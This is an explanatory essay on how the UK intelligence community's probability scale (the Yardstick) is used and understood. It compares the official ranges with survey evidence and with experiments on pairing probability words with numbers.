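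The list does little to stop readers from mistaking the confidence rating for a second measure of probability. In the six judgements with both labels, confidence rises as the probability moves away from 50%. "Highly likely" always comes with High, "likely" and "unlikely" with Moderate, and "realistic possibility" with Low. This may be natural, since analysts with better evidence are often more certain.

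A later list of individual ecosystems breaks the pattern. All of them have a "realistic possibility" of starting to collapse from 2030 or 2050, but the confidence rating is Low for the Amazon, the Congo Basin and the boreal forests, and "Medium" for the Himalayas and South East Asia's coral reefs and mangroves. Here the rating gives information that the probability term does not. "Medium" is not one of PHIA's ratings and presumably means Moderate. The reefs and mangroves also fall under the fifth key judgement, where the rating is Low. The UK Government may have meant Low to apply to the group as a whole, but it does not explain the difference.

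Two of the key judgements also fit poorly with PHIA's standards. The fourth has a confidence rating but no probability term, so readers have to infer from "High confidence" how likely the statement is to be true, as in the Iran estimate. The fifth gives a start date but no end date, so a collapse of the boreal forests that started in 2090 would still count as "from 2030".

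## What readers take the words to mean, 2022 to 2026

Until 2022 the Yardstick's terms mostly reached officials, although the National Crime Agency had printed the scale in public reports since 2018. Defence Intelligence began to publish updates on Twitter shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and posted President Putin's invasion plan a week before his forces crossed the border. *Ukraine*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, calls this a partial break with the British habit of releasing intelligence rarely and indirectly.

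Some updates drew hundreds of thousands of views, and more than 50,000 people a day were still reading them on the platform in November 2023, according to RUSI's *The ‘Ukraine Model’ for Intelligence Disclosure May Not be the New Normal*, by the RAF officer Jack Duffield. Davies adds that the Evening Standard newspaper ran an item based on the updates nearly every day. In February 2023 Defence Intelligence published a diagram of the Yardstick for readers who had wondered why it used terms such as "realistic possibility".

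The updates continued after the early interest in them faded. In one published in the Kyiv Post's *British Defence Intelligence Update Ukraine 6 December 2025* (2025), Defence Intelligence judged that Russia was "almost certainly" attacking Ukraine's energy network to cause a humanitarian crisis over the winter. On the Yardstick, "almost certainly" means a probability of at least about 95%, applied here to Russia's motive rather than to a forecast.

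### "Likely" in the House of Commons

On 17 October 2023 an explosion hit the Al-Ahli hospital in Gaza. Hamas blamed Israel, and Israel blamed a misfired rocket from Gaza. Six days later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, told Parliament that a missile fired from within Gaza, or part of one, had "likely" caused the blast. He credited the judgement to intelligence and weapons experts, according to the BBC's *Rishi Sunak says Al-Ahli hospital blast likely caused by missile from Gaza*.

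Duffield reads "likely" here as 55% to 75%. He thinks the choice of word, the six-day wait and the failure to name who fired the missile all show how uncertain the intelligence was, and he doubts that such uncertainty means much to the general public. His reading assumes that Sunak used the word as analysts do, which is plausible given whom Sunak credited. If so, the experts saw a 25% to 45% chance that something else caused the explosion, which nobody could have worked out from the word alone.

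Two days before Sunak spoke, Canada's Department of National Defence (2023) said "with a high degree of confidence" that Israel did not strike the hospital, and that an errant rocket from Gaza was the more likely cause. This is hard to compare with the British statement, though it sounds firmer, because Canada gave a confidence level for the claim that Israel was not responsible, while Sunak gave a probability that the missile came from Gaza.

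Other public assessments explain their probability terms. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on cyber threats, put the Yardstick before the key judgements in its May 2025 assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It headed the scale "How likely is a 'realistic possibility'?" One of the judgements was that, if defences lagged or stayed the same, there was a "realistic possibility" of critical systems becoming more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027. Readers who skip the scale probably wouldn't guess that the phrase officially means 40% to just under 50%.

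### The "average reader"

In 2023 Defence Intelligence said that the Yardstick "corresponds to the average reader's understanding of each term". In 2025 the UK government said more cautiously that the terms align "as closely as possible" with an average reader's understanding "in the context of what they are reading". Neither statement cites a survey of readers.

*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research finding that people interpret a probability word differently depending on the subject, for example on how severe a hazard's consequences would be. The Yardstick gives each term the same range for every subject, so it can't match the average reader's interpretation in every context.

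Two recent datasets allow a rough check. The first comes from *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Witt and De Werd, 2025), in which 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets saw a chart of people linked by lines to an insurgent group. Each line was labelled with an English probability term, and participants circled a percentage for the chance that the person belonged to the group. The terms were the Yardstick's, plus "roughly even chance" from ICD 203, and participants saw no table defining them.

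The second is much larger. *CAPphrase* (Kucharski) contains the results of an online quiz in which over 5,000 people assigned a number from 0% to 100% to each of 19 phrases, in random order. Thimons (2026) calculated summary figures from the 5,174 sets of answers in *Tidy Tuesday*. The last column below leaves out the lowest and highest tenth of the answers for each term.

| Term | Yardstick range | Dutch median | Quiz median | Middle 80% of quiz answers |
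|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to 5% | 30% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 10% | 5% | 1–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% | 20% | 5–30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40% to under 50% | 60% | 60% | 25–80% |
| Likely | 55–75% | 70% | 75% | 60–85% |
| Probable | 55–75% | Not tested | 75% | 60–85% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% | 90% | 75–95% |
| Almost certain | 95% to under 100% | 95% | 95% | 90–99% |

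Both groups put "realistic possibility" at 60%, which is inside the range for "likely". The samples have little in common, so this is the most secure finding in the table. Quiz participants also disagreed more about this phrase than any other, with a standard deviation of 20.5 percentage points, about twice that for "likely". *How likely is 'likely'?* (2026), an analysis of the same data by the AI model Claude, found that a quarter of participants put the phrase below 40%. At least half put it at 60% or higher, so at most about a quarter can have chosen a number in the official range. Some people evidently take the phrase to mean "this could really happen", while others take it to mean "this is no more than a possibility". Dhami and colleagues recommend that PHIA stop using the term.

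The quiz participants interpreted "unlikely" as less probable than the official scale intends. Their median was 20%, which the scale calls "highly unlikely". Because they also interpreted "realistic possibility" too high, the gap between the two terms seemed larger than it is. An analyst who raises an estimate from 35% to 40% must switch from "unlikely" to "realistic possibility", which the typical quiz participant would interpret as a jump from 20% to 60%.

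This is also the best evidence yet for Kent's fear that readers dismiss a 30% chance when they see a negative word. Dhami and colleagues mention a similar result in Wark's early survey, where people who read intelligence gave the terms lower numbers than the analysts who wrote it. The old Defence Intelligence scale suited the public better for "unlikely" and "highly unlikely", because the quiz medians for both terms fall inside its ranges. For "likely" and "highly likely", only the present ranges fit.

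Five of the eight quiz medians fall within the Yardstick's ranges, but all five are exactly on a limit, partly because people like round numbers. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, reports that more than half of the answers were multiples of ten and almost a third ended in five. This habit strengthens the case for gaps between the ranges, although the respondents were members of the public, not analysts.

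The Dutch participants put "remote chance" at three times the probability of "highly unlikely", although the Yardstick makes "remote chance" the less probable of the two. Their individual answers for "remote chance" ranged from 5% to 65%. Dhami and colleagues conclude that none of the current intelligence scales can convey very low probabilities, but the quiz results suggest a narrower explanation, that the Dutch participants may not have known the idiom. More than three quarters of the quiz participants spoke English as their first language, and the quiz median for "remote chance" was 5%.

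The participants were Dutch speakers reading English terms, so the results are useful for NATO, where allies share assessments, but are poor evidence of what a British minister understands. The sample was also small and made up of trainees and analysts, not the people who make decisions from their work. However, when the same term appeared twice in the chart, participants gave the same number 84% of the time, so most of the disagreement was between people.

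Kucharski's participants had chosen to take a quiz about probability words, and Thimons describes them as highly educated. About 2,000 said they lived in the UK and 1,400 in the United States. The mix of countries hardly matters, because Americans' estimates were only about 1.03 times those of Britons, other things being equal. A bigger limitation is that participants saw the phrases without context, so the quiz can show at most how readers initially interpret them. It can't directly test the government's claim about readers who see a term in an assessment.

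The quiz does support PHIA's decision to treat "likely" and "probable" as synonyms in the Yardstick. When participants had to say which word conveyed the higher probability, 53% chose "likely", close to an even split.

### Whether printing the numbers helps

Readers who don't share the official meanings can be told them, but the best experiments on how to do so used scales other than the Yardstick. Wintle and colleagues gave 924 members of the public eight statements from US intelligence reports, such as one that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. The statements used four terms from ICD 203. For each statement, participants gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought was intended.

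Everyone read the same statements, but in one of four formats. The first group saw only the words. The second could click on a link to the full table, and the third could hover over a term to see its range. The fourth saw the range in brackets after the term, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

The researchers scored how far each participant's range overlapped the official one. Suppose someone takes "very unlikely" to mean 1% to 15%, and the official range is 5% to 20%. The two ranges share 10 percentage points and together span 19, so the overlap is 53%.

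| Format | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to table | 39% | 64% |
| Pop-up range | 40% | 65% |
| Range in brackets | 66% | 82% |

Only the brackets made a large difference, partly because people rarely looked at the alternatives. Of those with the link, 47% opened the table at least once, and they opened it for an average of two of the eight statements. Low use explains only part of the result, because overlap was still only 44% among those who opened the table.

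*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) added a format that gave a numerical range without a probability term. The 1,202 participants, from Canada and the United States, first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. They then read an invented forecast about 1,000 displaced civilians that used a term alone, a term with its range, or the range alone.

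Among people who had seen the full scale, 40% of best estimates fell inside the official range when the forecast used words alone, compared with 69% when it used numbers, with or without words. Other readers of the words-only forecasts had seen a version of the scale without numbers, and their best estimates were not significantly worse, so showing readers the numbers beforehand helped very little when the forecast itself used only words.

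Among readers who saw only the words, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were both at or close to 50%, even though the words are opposites. Some 37% of that group answered 49%, 50% or 51%, compared with 9% of those who saw words and numbers and 6% of those who saw only numbers. Mandel and Irwin suspect that many meant "don't know". The scenario may also have prompted unsure readers to answer 50%, because the forecast was that half of the civilians would survive, or die. When the researchers removed the answers between 49% and 51%, the advantage of numbers shrank but did not disappear.

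In both experiments, a participant who sees "60% to 90%" and is then asked what the analyst meant has the answer on the screen. The score therefore measures whether readers notice and accept the official meaning, not whether they then make better decisions. Duke's more recent experiments also found that numbers helped people understand probability phrases.

Nobody seems to have run such a test with the Yardstick's own ranges. Dhami and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was unknown how much a table would have helped their participants. The NCSC puts the scale on the page before the judgements, so readers don't have to click to see it, but this is close to the arrangement that helped Mandel and Irwin's words-only group so little. Adding the ranges in brackets would probably help most with "realistic possibility", where readers' own guesses vary most.

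### The dispute over words and numbers

The UK government's concern that numbers would look too precise is reasonable for single figures, but numerical estimates can also be ranges, as Dhami and colleagues point out. The concern doesn't apply to printing "likely (55–75%)", because the government already defines "likely" as that range.

Dhami and Mandel accept that analysts find numbers harder to produce than words, and that readers who are weak at arithmetic may misunderstand them. They argue that training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are inherent. Some evidence suggests that analysts can adapt. Wintle and colleagues describe how Barnes's Canadian unit put scores out of ten beside its probability terms between 2004 and 2011, as in "very unlikely (1/10)". Staff objected at first that the numbers would look like scientific measurements, but they got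 used to them, and Barnes reported that they paid more attention to the judgements as a result.

Numbers also allow finer scoring. An analyst who writes "likely" could mean 56% or 74%, so scores based on the Yardstick's terms can't show whether one analyst consistently does better than another within that range.

The difference is greatest when somebody has to combine judgements. Suppose a country will test a missile this week only if the weather clears and a replacement part arrives. Analysts consider each of these "likely", and neither affects the other. The chance of both is the product of the two probabilities:

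- at the bottom of the range, 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.30, or 30%
- at the top of the range, 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, or 56%

The test could therefore be "unlikely", a "realistic possibility" or barely "likely". A reader who sees "likely" twice may well assume that the test itself is likely, but that is true only at the very top of the range. If the analysts had given 65% for each event, the probability of the test would be 42%, a "realistic possibility".

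However, this example supports using single figures, not ranges. Two ranges of 55% to 75% produce the same spread as two uses of "likely". In *Arithmetic computation with probability words and numbers* (Mandel, Dhami and colleagues, 2021), people calculated better with single numbers than with words, but no better with numerical ranges than with words. Advocates of numbers can offer ranges to answer the charge of false precision, or single figures to make arithmetic easier, but neither format does both. An analyst could give a best estimate and a range together, though the sentence would be longer.

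Precise figures also don't remove the need to judge how events are connected. If the same storm could ground the missile and delay the part, the two events would tend to happen or fail together. The chance of both would then be higher than the 42% a reader would get by multiplying 65% by 65%. Analysts who know the subject are usually better placed to do this calculation than the minister who reads their work, and they can report the result in words.

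People also find words easier and more natural to use than numbers, which is some help to analysts writing to a deadline. Words also carry a sense of direction that numbers lack. "Realistic possibility" draws attention to the chance that something will happen, and "unlikely" to the chance that it won't. A busy minister may want this signal. Teigen (2022), in *Combining verbal forecasts*, notes that conversion tables don't capture everything words do in everyday language.

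The recommendation implied by a probability word has a drawback for intelligence analysts, who are supposed to inform policy without recommending it. Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found that words conveyed implicit recommendations more clearly than they conveyed probabilities, and that numbers did the reverse. When a forecaster had given an event a low probability, numbers made the forecaster more credible than words did if the event happened, but less credible if it didn't. The format made no difference to credibility for high-probability forecasts.

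Mandel and Irwin note that people who send probabilities tend to prefer words and people who receive them tend to prefer numbers, so preferences don't settle which to use. A word followed by a bracketed range provides both. In their experiment this format worked as well as the range alone, so keeping the word did no measurable harm. They conclude that the word adds nothing, and cite a study of cancer treatment by Knapp and colleagues in which people overestimated the risk of side effects much more when a word such as "common" accompanied the number. That study used terms for how often side effects occur and gave only an upper limit, such as "up to 1 in 10", so it is weak evidence against "likely (55–75%)", which gives both ends of the range.
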